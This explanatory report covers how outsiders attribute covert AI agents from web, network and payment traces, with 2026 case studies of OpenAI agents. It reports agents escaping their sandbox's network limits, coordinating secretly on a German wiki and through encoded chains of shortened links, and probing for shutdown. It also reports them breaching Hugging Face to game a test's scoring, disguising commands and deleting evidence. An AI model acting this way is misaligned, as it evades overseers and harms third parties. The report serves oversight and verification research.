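# External footprints of covertly deployed AI agents on the web and in financial systems

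## External traces and the steps of attribution

When an AI agent loads web pages, opens accounts, posts code or pays for things on the open internet, the other parties log the activity for their own reasons. Attribution means using such records to establish who is behind an activity, with a stated degree of confidence. Security researchers have long done this for hackers and spammers, and in 2026 outsiders did it for two groups of OpenAI agents. Attribution is harder when an organisation hides the fact that it runs agents.

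In the strict sense, an AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing each action itself, using tools or a browser. Asked to book a table for four on Friday, an agent might search for restaurants, read their pages, fill in a booking form and try a second restaurant if the first is full, without anyone having specified those steps beforehand. A scripted bot carries out steps that its author fixed in advance, such as loading a shop's page every ten minutes and sending an email when the price drops. Both can use the same browser on the same rented computer, which is a large part of why attribution is difficult.

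The developer builds the model or the agent and the operator runs it, though one organization may do both. An agent's external footprint is the records its activity leaves with parties other than its developer. For the dinner booking, the footprint consists of entries in two restaurants' server logs, a confirmation on an email provider's machines, and perhaps a card deposit in a bank's records.

An undeclared agent program is an organisation's development or use of AI agents that it has hidden from those entitled to know of it. For example, a lender has an undeclared program if its regulator requires a list of its automated systems and it leaves out the agents that write to its late payers. A hobbyist who tells nobody about an agent does not have an undeclared program, because nobody had a legal right to know.

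### Why anyone would look from outside

A law or treaty might limit developers to AI tools that wait for a person to direct each step, or allow agents but require developers to declare them. Someone would then have to check that developers complied. A developer that broke the rule could hide its own logs, but it would have much less control over the records kept by banks and websites.

Work on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on chips rather than on the traces agents leave on the web and in financial systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check on each other. They would locate AI chips, through physical inspections or features built into the chips, and then check what the chips are doing. Where the technology is not ready, they would supplement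 these checks with whistleblowers and staff interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checking: security features inside chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, sensors for things like power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence work. As in an audit, if inspectors know of every large cluster of chips, and the declared uses account for nearly all of the computing, little computing power is left for a big secret project.

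Outside behaviour plays a minor role in both works. Scher and Thiergart list "external deployment monitoring", which means estimating how capable a country's AI systems are from their economic impact, the state of automation or direct interaction with them. They rate its feasibility as medium, on a timescale of one to three years. They are more confident that economic data, including private financial data, would reveal a country that was earning large returns from AI. They reason that owners of powerful systems will probably deploy them widely because doing so brings in a lot of money. But they say that using AI for AI development or cyber operations may be hard to detect, and a covert agent program could easily be doing either.

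Baker and colleagues are more skeptical of the idea. They think sources such as news reports and social media posts could reveal signs of a forbidden deployment through its economic, scientific or military effects, though possibly only after the harm. An observer may also struggle to tell whether an advance came from ordinary work, permitted AI or forbidden AI. They class this kind of evidence, along with financial audits, as supplementary, because a determined violator could evade it or because it covers too little. They add that the effort of evading it may expose the violator to a stronger check. Testing a company's public AI products would not be enough, since it misses non-public deployments, which in their examples include disinformation farms and cyber attacks.

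Baker and colleagues consider only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they concede that a frontier model could be dangerous without large-scale deployment. A few hundred agents on rented computing capacity would probably fall far below the scale they consider. The external signs that both works discuss, such as growth and automation, are also large and slow. A web session or a card payment is much smaller and quicker, and interpreting it raises different problems.

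### The five questions

Getting from a line in a log to an undeclared program takes five answers, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. **Is the activity automated?** A person may be at the keyboard, perhaps one who types fast and uses an odd browser.
2. **Is it an AI agent?** Most automation is scripted, and most of it is dull.
3. **Which agent or model is it?** The answer may concern the model or the harness, the software that connects a model to a browser or other tools and carries out its chosen actions.
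4. **Who operates it?** Thousands of unrelated customers can run the same commercial agent, so naming the product does not name the operator.
5. **Was it declared?** No traffic log contains this. Someone has to compare the finding with a register, a contract or a filing.

The second question is subtle because a web server may receive identical clicks from two different kinds of agent. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, a running count of bot visits to more than 5,000 websites, puts them in separate categories. AI agents use a real browser to complete complex tasks for a person, while "automated agents" drive a browser programmatically without direct human supervision. The two differ in what chooses the clicks, which the server has to infer from the pattern of clicks.

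On the fourth question, Baker and colleagues consider the related problem of whether to blame a cloud provider or its customer for a violation. They suggest requiring providers to report violations by their customers. A report would then be evidence against the customer, while failure to report something the provider should have noticed would make the provider a suspect. The same requirement might work for agents, but only where the provider could reasonably have known what its customer was running.

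If an investigator is 90% sure of each of the five answers, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is only about 59% (0.9⁵). The evidence need not arrive in order. A whistleblower might supply the fourth and fifth answers on the first day, and investigators can then check that account against the logs, which is much easier than piecing it together from the logs alone.

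### What each party can see

Every request to a website comes from an IP address, the number to which the network sends the reply. Public registers list the companies that hold each block of addresses, so a site owner can often tell a household connection from a machine at a hosting provider, a firm that rents out computers in data centres. The request also carries HTTP headers, lines of text with details such as the name and version of the visitor's software. That software writes the headers itself, so they can be false. Before an encrypted page loads, the visitor's software and the site agree on how to encrypt the connection in an exchange called a TLS handshake. The visitor's first message is unencrypted and lists the encryption methods its software supports. Two programs whose headers name the same browser can send different lists.

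A content delivery network is a company whose servers sit between websites and their visitors, passing on pages and filtering traffic. Its advantage is that it handles traffic for many sites. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, who work for Cloudflare, report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web is behind the company's network. If one client visits four hundred unrelated shops in an hour, each shop records a single visit, and only the network is in a position to record all the visits.

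| Observer | What it can see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Addresses, headers, pages requested, form entries; also typing and mouse movement, if a script on the page collects them | The same visitor's activity on other sites |
| Content delivery network | Addresses, handshakes and requests across all its customers' sites | Sites outside its network; the operator's name |
| Internet or hosting provider | The paying customer, the addresses that customer's machines contact, times and volumes | The content of encrypted connections |
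| Payment firm | The account holder, the merchant, the amount and the time | What the customer or the agent did before paying |
| Blockchain analyst | Every transfer between addresses on a public cryptocurrency ledger | The people behind the addresses |

Websites and content delivery networks are best placed to answer the first three questions, but providers and payment firms hold the names needed to answer the fourth. Neither group can normally see the other's records.

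IP addresses deserve particular caution. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* warns that a region with a lot of bot traffic does not necessarily have many bot operators, because hosting, routing and VPNs (services that relay a user's traffic through another location) all affect where traffic appears to come from. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs in its own cloud machine, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that 99.3% of requests in a sample of its traffic came from cloud and delivery-network addresses. If a person in Lisbon books dinner through Muse, the request will almost always reach the restaurant from a data-centre address. That address hides the user, and because ordinary customers now use such agents, it is no longer much reason for suspicion.

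### How much ordinary agent traffic there is

An undeclared program would have to stand out from a large volume of other automated traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published at the end of September, reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. Estimates vary widely between providers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, compares Cloudflare's June figure of 57.5% of webpage requests with 53% from Thales, a French security firm that says automated traffic overtook human traffic in 2023. Known Agents reports that bots make only 35% of visits to the websites in its index. No provider sees the whole web, and they do not all count the same thing.

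They also define "agent" differently. When Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the crossover in June, he called the data "a bit messy". SiliconANGLE (2026) added that search crawlers and other standard bots were numerous long before AI agents. Most of the headline number comes from these older kinds of bots or from crawlers that collect text for AI companies.

The best late-2026 figures for telling AI agents in the strict sense from other bots come from DataDome, a firm that sells bot detection. Pogorelec reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests on its network in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the previous quarter. Two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of them. Agentic browsers, the category closest to the strict definition of an AI agent, made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the average monthly total for the quarter. Similarly,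 in counts from Known Agents, the fifteen busiest types of bot make about 99.9% of bot visits, and AI agents in the strict sense are not among them.

Recognised agents are still a very small share of traffic, but that share is changing very quickly. DataDome's figure for agentic browsers was 12.5 million in August and rose almost fivefold over the following month, partly because Muse became fully available on September 22. In the Muse sample, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. A data-centre machine filling in a form might have looked odd in the spring of 2026, but by October this was normal behaviour for a mass-market product, and any detector using a baseline from August was out of date.

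These counts also leave out the traffic that matters most for a covert program. Website owners can allow or block a crawler by name, but an agent that uses a regular browser has no such name. Osmonbekov makes the general point that detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known signature. Known Agents has a category for undocumented AI agents, which account for 0.2% of bot visits, but it consists of crawlers that somebody has already noticed. Nobody has measured the share of web sessions that come from undeclared agent programs.

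### What a single flag is worth

That missing number, the base rate, decides how far to trust a detector. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that 1 session in 100,000 comes from an undeclared program. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of those sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, which sounds excellent. Out of 10 million sessions, 100 belong to the program and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 others. The chance that a flagged session really belongs to the program is

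$$\frac{0.99\times 0.00001}{0.99\times 0.00001+0.001\times 0.99999}\approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. The detector has done something useful, since it has raised the probability nearly a thousandfold, but anyone who acts on the flag alone will be wrong 99 times in 100.

The true false-flag rate may be higher than 0.1%. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study of bot-detection systems that found "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% caused by errors on real traffic. A soft block typically means a puzzle or a reduced page, which is milder than an accusation, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, at a false-flag rate of 7%, the same calculation gives about 7,000 wrong flags for every correct one.

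In theory, a second flag helps a great deal. Each flag is 990 times as likely for a session from the program as for any other session (99% divided by 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds by 990. If the odds start at 1 to 99,999, one flag raises them to roughly 1 to 101. If an investigator knows that two sessions share an operator, and the detector flags both independently, the odds rise to about 9.8 to 1, a probability of 91%.

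The 91% figure holds only if the investigator examined exactly two sessions and the detector flagged both. An innocent operator with 1,000 sessions has about a 26% chance of getting two or more false flags, so two flags found in a long history are much weaker evidence.

The bigger problem is that the two flags are probably not independent. Detectors usually misfire on people with an unusual setup, such as a rare browser, a privacy extension, a screen reader or an employer's proxy server, and those people bring the same setup to the next session. The flags are worth combining because the sessions share an operator, but that also makes it likely that the flags share a cause. If an innocent visitor who has been flagged once has an even chance of being flagged again, the second flag raises the probability from about 1% to only about 2%, instead of the 91% that independent flags would give.

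Two ways around this look more promising than running the same detector again. One is to narrow the search first. If an insider's tip reduces it to a set of sessions in which 1 in 1,000 belongs to the program, a single flag from the same detector is right about half the time. The other is to take the second piece of evidence from a different kind of record, such as a payment to compare with a handshake, because using an unusual browser doesn't directly affect payment records. Both pieces of evidence can still mislead together, since a person who cares enough about privacy to use an unusual browser may also prefer an unusual way to pay.

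## How outsiders traced two groups of OpenAI agents in 2026

Twice in the summer of 2026, outsiders had to work out who was running a group of AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's. Independent researchers used public records to trace one group, which was active on a nearly abandoned German wiki, to OpenAI before the company had acknowledged anything. The other group broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion almost command by command but could not name the operator until OpenAI came forward.

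### The message board on a German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx and colleagues, September 4, 2026) described about 18,000 posts that AI agents had made since May, mostly on DseWiki. People had edited this 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers only about 20 times in the past decade. The agents chose their own names, of which NDTV reported more than 3,700.

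The agents worked on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then had a break of about 43 minutes, when it could search the web but had not seen the remaining questions, and after that only about a minute per question. An agent that could get answers from others had a large advantage. The agents were supposed only to read the web, but they discovered that some old wikis accept edits in unusual ways.

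Their first known attempt to edit a public wiki was on May 11, on a site other than DseWiki. They first posted on DseWiki on May 24, starting with lists of useful links. Activity jumped on June 16, when they started messaging each other directly and working together on their answers.

By June 19 at the latest, a moderator had noticed the agents' posts and was deleting the pages in alphabetical order. One agent saw the pattern and made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The moderator was the first outsider known to have seen the posts, about two months before the researchers did. The posts must have looked like a lot of junk to someone looking after a quiet hobby site, so deleting them was sensible, but it nearly destroyed the evidence. DseWiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters, so Von Arx and colleagues could rebuild most of the deleted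 pages from the edit history, though a few are permanently lost.

Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on June 22 and came back only on July 1 and 2. Thirty-three OpenAI-linked addresses visited the wiki on June 26.

The researchers who found all this in late August were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd. *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that they were searching for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. According to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they did this partly by asking Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue, then following up the patterns it suggested. This method probably works best when the model consulted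 resembles the agents that left the traces.

### What pointed to OpenAI

Five kinds of evidence tied the posts to OpenAI, and most of them are weak alone.

About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The names were an excellent lead, but they did not prove a connection to OpenAI, because anyone can type any name into an open wiki and these agents also posed as the site's moderators. A hoax would be strange, though, since somebody would have had to invent thousands of names and keep posting for weeks on a site with almost no readers.

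Most of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a hosting provider that OpenAI and a great many other organisations use, so an Azure address alone gives almost no clue to the operator. The agents also used addresses from Amazon's and DigitalOcean's clouds and from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

The content of the posts is much better evidence, but mainly that the visitors were AI agents. They traded answers to questions with very short time limits, tried to predict which questions they would get next, and set up signals to discover when they would be shut down. A scripted bot would not do this, and it is hard to see why a person would. The timed questions also suggest that a developer was training or testing its models, rather than that a customer was using them, though several developers might set tasks like these.

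One exchange is stronger evidence of who operated the agents. On June 20 an agent posted a way around the network restrictions in OpenAI's sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which an agent's commands run. Fourteen minutes later another agent reported that the method had worked. If both reports were accurate, the two agents were running in the same kind of OpenAI environment. An outsider could not check that without knowing what OpenAI's sandbox looks like from the inside.

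The wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, which is how the researchers knew about the visits from OpenAI. In June, nobody had yet written about the posts, so OpenAI staff had little other reason to read a dormant German programming wiki. However, visits from OpenAI addresses do not always come from employees. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot may open a web page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, so a puzzled moderator could have caused a visit by asking ChatGPT about the page, and a hoaxer could have done the same on purpose.

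Von Arx and colleagues separate the activity they attribute to individuals at OpenAI, and 30% of it fell on June 26. If they sorted the visits correctly, this is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the posts by late June. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI ran the agents, because a company might well investigate thousands of strange posts bearing its name even if it had nothing to do with them.

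The sudden stop would mean very little by itself, since a test may simply end, but its timing is more informative. If the posting had been equally likely to end on any day of that month, the chance of it ending on the day of the first OpenAI visit or the day after would be about 1 in 15. This coincidence multiplies the odds of a connection by 15 at most, which is far from proof. The visits and the stop could also be explained if the agents belonged to a customer using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI looked into the posts and closed the customer's account. Only the content of the posts counts against this explanation, especially the references to OpenAI's own sandbox.

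The five items are more convincing together because they do not all come from the same party. One hoaxer could have supplied the names, the content and the Azure addresses, but would have found it much harder to get OpenAI's staff to appear at the right time. Von Arx and colleagues still called their account a best guess.

On September 4 an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents were the company's, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company said the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards, but did not say when it had found out. Nolan adds that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured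 anyone.

### The search for more sites

Von Arx and colleagues published their data along with the report, and other people used it within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names and phrases that the OpenAI agents reused. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he and other volunteers in a chat group called Swarmchasers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds consisted of only a few posts, and many lack independent confirmation.

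Other searchers got different totals. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the work of six investigators or groups for Reuters. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The reporters could not verify every claim, but everyone they spoke to put the number above ten. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners run by two universities. (A link shortener is a service that turns a long web address into a short one.)

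The investigators used several kinds of match, of varying strength. Some found identical strings of text posted on DseWiki and another site around the same time, which is strong evidence of a common origin if the string is long and unusual enough. A reused username is somewhat weaker evidence. A shared subject, such as cancer rates in Iowa, is weaker still, because students and public health workers look those up too. Some investigators traced posts to Azure addresses, which add as little evidence here as they did on DseWiki. Since September 4, anyone has been able to copy names from the published data and plant them elsewhere, so a match is much stronger evidence if the other site's own records date it before then.

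Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces of the agents on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The agents had requested one campus news link tens of thousands of times, writing their queries about FBI crime data into a public log. The log also contained another person's access key for that data, which the agents had found on the open web.

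The volunteers were better at linking sites to each other than to a company. Most of the new sites had no equivalent of the OpenAI visits or the sudden stop, and Axios reports that volunteers could read the posts on them but could not tell who was running the agents. A site with three short posts can be linked to OpenAI only through DseWiki, where the same odd strings appear and where OpenAI has admitted to the agents. That inference is reasonable when the strings match exactly but weak when the sites only share a topic.

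Searching this way would also miss any group of agents that had never posted on DseWiki and shared no names or phrases with those that had. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used. It replied that a wider review had so far found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

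Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts, and it detected the intruder from several signals that fitted together. It then used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained many real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

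Hugging Face concluded from these records that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole intrusion. The log showed thousands of actions across many short-lived sandboxes. The company thought the harness looked like one built for security research. It did not know which model was used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one. It named no operator and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

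Hugging Face published a much more detailed timeline on July 27, after OpenAI had come forward. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day. The intruder took 7,677 actions on July 11, the busiest day, as it spread through Hugging Face's internal network, and 1,130 on July 13, as it copied out data and cleaned up.

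Hugging Face could be this precise partly because it was lucky enough to find some of the agents' own logs. Before reaching the company, the agents had taken over a sandbox at another provider and used it as a base. Hugging Face recovered the logs from that sandbox while fighting off the intrusion, decoded most of what the agents had encrypted, and matched the commands to its own platform logs. Few victims would obtain such records or have the staff to interpret them.

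One clue pointed towards an AI developer. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, two tests of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The answers to such a test could be useful to somebody running an AI agent through it, but would be of little use to an ordinary thief. However, the paper and code for ExploitGym are public, so the clue would at best have led to a list of suspects.

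OpenAI itself identified the agents as its own. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that a security alert on July 19 led it to the agents' activity, that it connected this activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and that it disclosed its involvement the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a more revealing account based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI had found some Hugging Face credentials in its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the two incidents were one. The companies had already been in touch on July 16 about the attack, but OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

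Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had used, and OpenAI knew which credentials its agents had found. Comparing the two lists linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents, which could not be done from the 17,000 log entries alone. A regulator with the power to demand both lists could in principle have made the same match without waiting for either company to make contact, if it knew which developers to ask.

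### The links that stayed public

The agents that hacked Hugging Face also left a public trail, but nobody outside OpenAI and Hugging Face described it until September 25. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how Alex Forman, Mishka Kharlov and Will Tom found it. On September 11, the three learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their startup's product, Parse, in June. They wondered whether the agents had used URL scanners, which are public services that open a link and report what is there, so they started searching them.

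On one scanner, the three found a dozen links from a public link shortener. Each led to a page with a fragment of encoded text and the identifier of the next link. When they joined and decoded the fragments from one chain, they had a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain contained a reference to the internal server from which OpenAI's agents fetch software packages.

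The agents built these chains of links because they could open web pages but could not easily send data. They could get an outside service to assemble and run a program by storing it in small pieces across many links.

Over the next two weeks the team scanned millions of the shortener's links from the period of the attack and found that the agents had created almost a million of them. The team followed the chains and recovered more than 80,000 payloads (scripts or other blocks of data). Decoding them was laborious because the agents had used hundreds of formats. Some payloads were under several layers of encoding and encryption, and some of the keys were in other chains.

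On September 21 the team told Hugging Face, which confirmed that the payloads matched material from its own investigation. This is strong evidence, because a hoaxer is unlikely to guess the details of a company's internal network. The payloads included working details of the attack and access keys that Hugging Face had revoked in July. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links, which had been open to anyone for more than two months.

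Forman and colleagues had an easier task than the wiki researchers because they only had to tie the links to an attack that OpenAI had already admitted to. If somebody had decoded the same links in mid-July, the chain that mentioned OpenAI's package server might have pointed to the company several days before it came forward. But no outsider then had a reason to go through millions of shortened links.

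The links also show behaviour that neither company had made public. The agents searched Hugging Face's internal chat, continued after a warning that the data was sensitive, and tried to delete evidence of what they had done. They also tried to build software to solve the puzzles that websites use to stop bots from opening accounts.

### Checking the outside view against the inside one

Attributions by outsiders usually can't be checked because the operator's own records are private, but investigators were able to see OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, though Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied more than 70,000 messages and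 files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

Hugging Face correctly concluded that the attacker was autonomous and, later, that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Its July 27 timeline was wrong, or at least vague, about their number, referring only to "the agent". Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents that share credentials, tools and a base can look like a single intruder to the victim. The same problem is likely to affect any estimate of a covert program's size based on traces at one victim.

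The agents' motive was even harder to establish. Hugging Face believed that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had got them. An agent might open the same files for either reason, so server logs could not have revealed the motive. Even the inside accounts differ somewhat, as OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

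OpenAI's statement confirmed the researchers' main claim about the wiki. The researchers could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested, because they could not see the agents' private reasoning, which stayed within OpenAI. They also inferred that OpenAI had intervened in June to stop the posting. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this, though the employees' comments to Reuters make it more likely.

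The outsiders also found things that the inside reports left out. OpenAI and METR both published their reports on August 26, and neither report explicitly mentions the wiki. METR's team had little chance to find it, because OpenAI had set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which began four days after the posting on DseWiki had all but stopped. OpenAI's report does say that agents sometimes left notes for each other in external systems, and it gives an invented example of a message hidden in a web address. Only a reader who already knew about the wiki might recognise it in that passage.

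A developer's own records can be wrong, too. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. The cases they saw were all small. Even so, records on somebody else's server are useful because the agent would have to tamper with those as well to make the two versions agree.

People who have the records may also fail to understand them. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internal message board, along with some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how important these observations were, and the attack on Hugging Face began a few days later.

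### Why these agents were easy to trace

Even so, outsiders were slow to link the traces to OpenAI. Each delay in this table runs from the first known activity to the day somebody publicly made that link.

| Trace | Activity | First outsider to notice | Publicly tied to OpenAI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on DseWiki | May 24 to July 2 | A moderator, by June 19 | September 4, by researchers | 103 days |
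| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 21, by OpenAI | 12 days |
| Chains of shortened links | During the July attack | The Parse team, after September 11 | September 25, by researchers | About 11 weeks |

OpenAI itself ended the shortest delay. When outsiders had to connect the agents to OpenAI on their own, they took more than ten weeks, even though the agents had made little effort to hide where they came from.

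The agents on the wiki had no approved way to talk to each other, so they wrote readable messages on public pages, where both unknown fellow agents and researchers could find them. An organisation that wanted its agents to cooperate in secret would give them a private channel, leaving no message board to discover. It would also presumably keep the agents from signing their work with its name and its staff from visiting the wiki from company addresses.

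OpenAI's cooperation mattered at least as much. The company confirmed the wiki case a day after the report came out and identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack. A government hiding a program would have denied both. The wiki researchers would then have had a good but circumstantial case, and Hugging Face would have had a very detailed record of the attack without knowing who was behind it.

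Neither group of agents was strictly an undeclared program, since OpenAI openly trains and tests agents, but for weeks the company kept quiet about how some of them had behaved. Nolan reports that no US law required it to disclose such incidents, though the European Union's AI Act may have. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore still could not tell whether OpenAI had reported the incident before the researchers exposed it.

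## Telling an AI agent from a person or a scripted bot

The agents on the German wiki wrote about their tasks in public and often put OpenAI's name in their usernames. Most agents leave much less evidence. An agent that books a flight fills in the same form and gets the same booking as a person, so the site's owner has to work out from the visit itself whether the visitor was a person, an agent or a scripted bot.

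A website visitor may be a person, a scraper, a scripted browser or an AI agent. A simple scraper downloads a page's code without opening a browser. A scripted browser is a real browser that a program steers through fixed steps, usually with an automation library such as Playwright. Many AI agents use the same libraries.

### What a site can read before anyone types

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) compared all of these visitors in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. They built ten honeysites, websites for attracting and recording automated visitors, and sent three scrapers, three scripted-browser tools and six AI agents to them in January and February 2026. They also visited the sites themselves with ordinary Chrome and Firefox browsers.

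A site first receives the visitor's IP address, which mostly depends on where the visitor's software runs. Scrapers, scripts and agents on the researchers' computers all shared a university connection. Among the agents that ran in the cloud, ChatGPT Agent always came from a single network, and 88% of its addresses belonged to hosting providers. The cloud versions of Skyvern and Browser Use each came from more than 30 networks. Hosting providers owned only 1% to 2% of their addresses because both services send their traffic through household connections, so they look like home users by address alone.

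A TLS fingerprint is a short signature computed from the first message of the TLS handshake. The scrapers had distinctive fingerprints because they do not use a browser's encryption software. Chrome produced much the same few fingerprints whether a person, a Selenium script or a local agent was using it. ChatGPT Agent had its own fingerprint because it offers an unusually long list of encryption methods.

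Scrapers such as cURL identify themselves in their HTTP headers by default, while scripted browsers and agents usually send the headers of the browser they run in. A crawler can also copy those headers. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, the operator of a site that deliberately attracts crawlers showed requests from a crawler attributed to Alibaba's Qwen. Each request named Chrome as the browser and Google as the referring page. A single request like this looks like a person following a search result, but these arrived in a spike exactly on the hour.

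Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read the browser fingerprint, a set of browser and device properties such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A simple scraper has no such fingerprint because it does not run the script. Scripted browsers often set a standard flag indicating that a program controls them. Some agents have odd but very stable values. For example, ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and Skyvern always reported 32, which would be strange for a home computer. But these values come from the rented machine rather than the AI, and an agent that runs inside its user's own browser, like Claude for Chrome, inherits most of that browser's properties.

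Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which tool made each visit. They included people as a category and left out the scrapers. The classifier was right 60% of the time using addresses alone, 45% using TLS fingerprints alone, 93% using browser fingerprints alone, and 99% using all three. The comparison with people is weak because the study had only 40 human visits, all from the researchers' two Linux computers, so each test of the classifier included about eight.

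### Why agents type and click the way they do

A site learns more from typing, scrolling and mouse movement because of how an agent works. At each step, the harness sends the model a screenshot of the page, the page's code or both. The model replies with an action, such as entering "San Francisco" in a field, and the harness carries it out almost instantly before sending back a new view. The model has therefore settled the whole text before the first letter appears. It also chooses where to click but not the pointer's path, whereas a person steers the pointer continuously and corrects it along the way.

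In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared how agents and people behaved on a honeysite they had set up. The agents' pointers jumped to the target and clicked, with no movement in between, while people's pointers left a continuous curved trail. Agents that seemed to work from the page's code often scrolled directly to the element they needed. Those that seemed to work from screenshots scrolled in several short bursts, which fits a model processing each new view before scrolling further.

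ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text all at once, and Claude for Chrome normally changed a field's contents without pressing any keys. (ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but still pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut.) The other three agents pressed keys, as Claude did when instructed to type. Wang and colleagues measured how long each visitor held a key down and how long it waited before pressing the next. The last column adds up the average times for a 20-character entry.

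| Visitor | Key held down (ms) | Gap before next key (ms) | Time for 20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.03 seconds |
| Browser Use | 10.19 | 5.31 | 0.3 seconds |
| Skyvern | 11.33 | 9.52 | 0.4 seconds |
| Manus | 52.92 | 1.39 | 1.1 seconds |
| Students | 97.48 | 120.43 | 4.2 seconds |

The students also typed far less regularly. The standard deviation of the gaps between their keystrokes was 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed.

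Some of these typing rhythms come from the harness's settings. Skyvern's public source code sets a gap of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, close to the measured 9.52, and uses keystrokes only for the last 20 characters of a long text. The language model doesn't determine that gap, and a software update could change it.

### How accurate FP-Agent was

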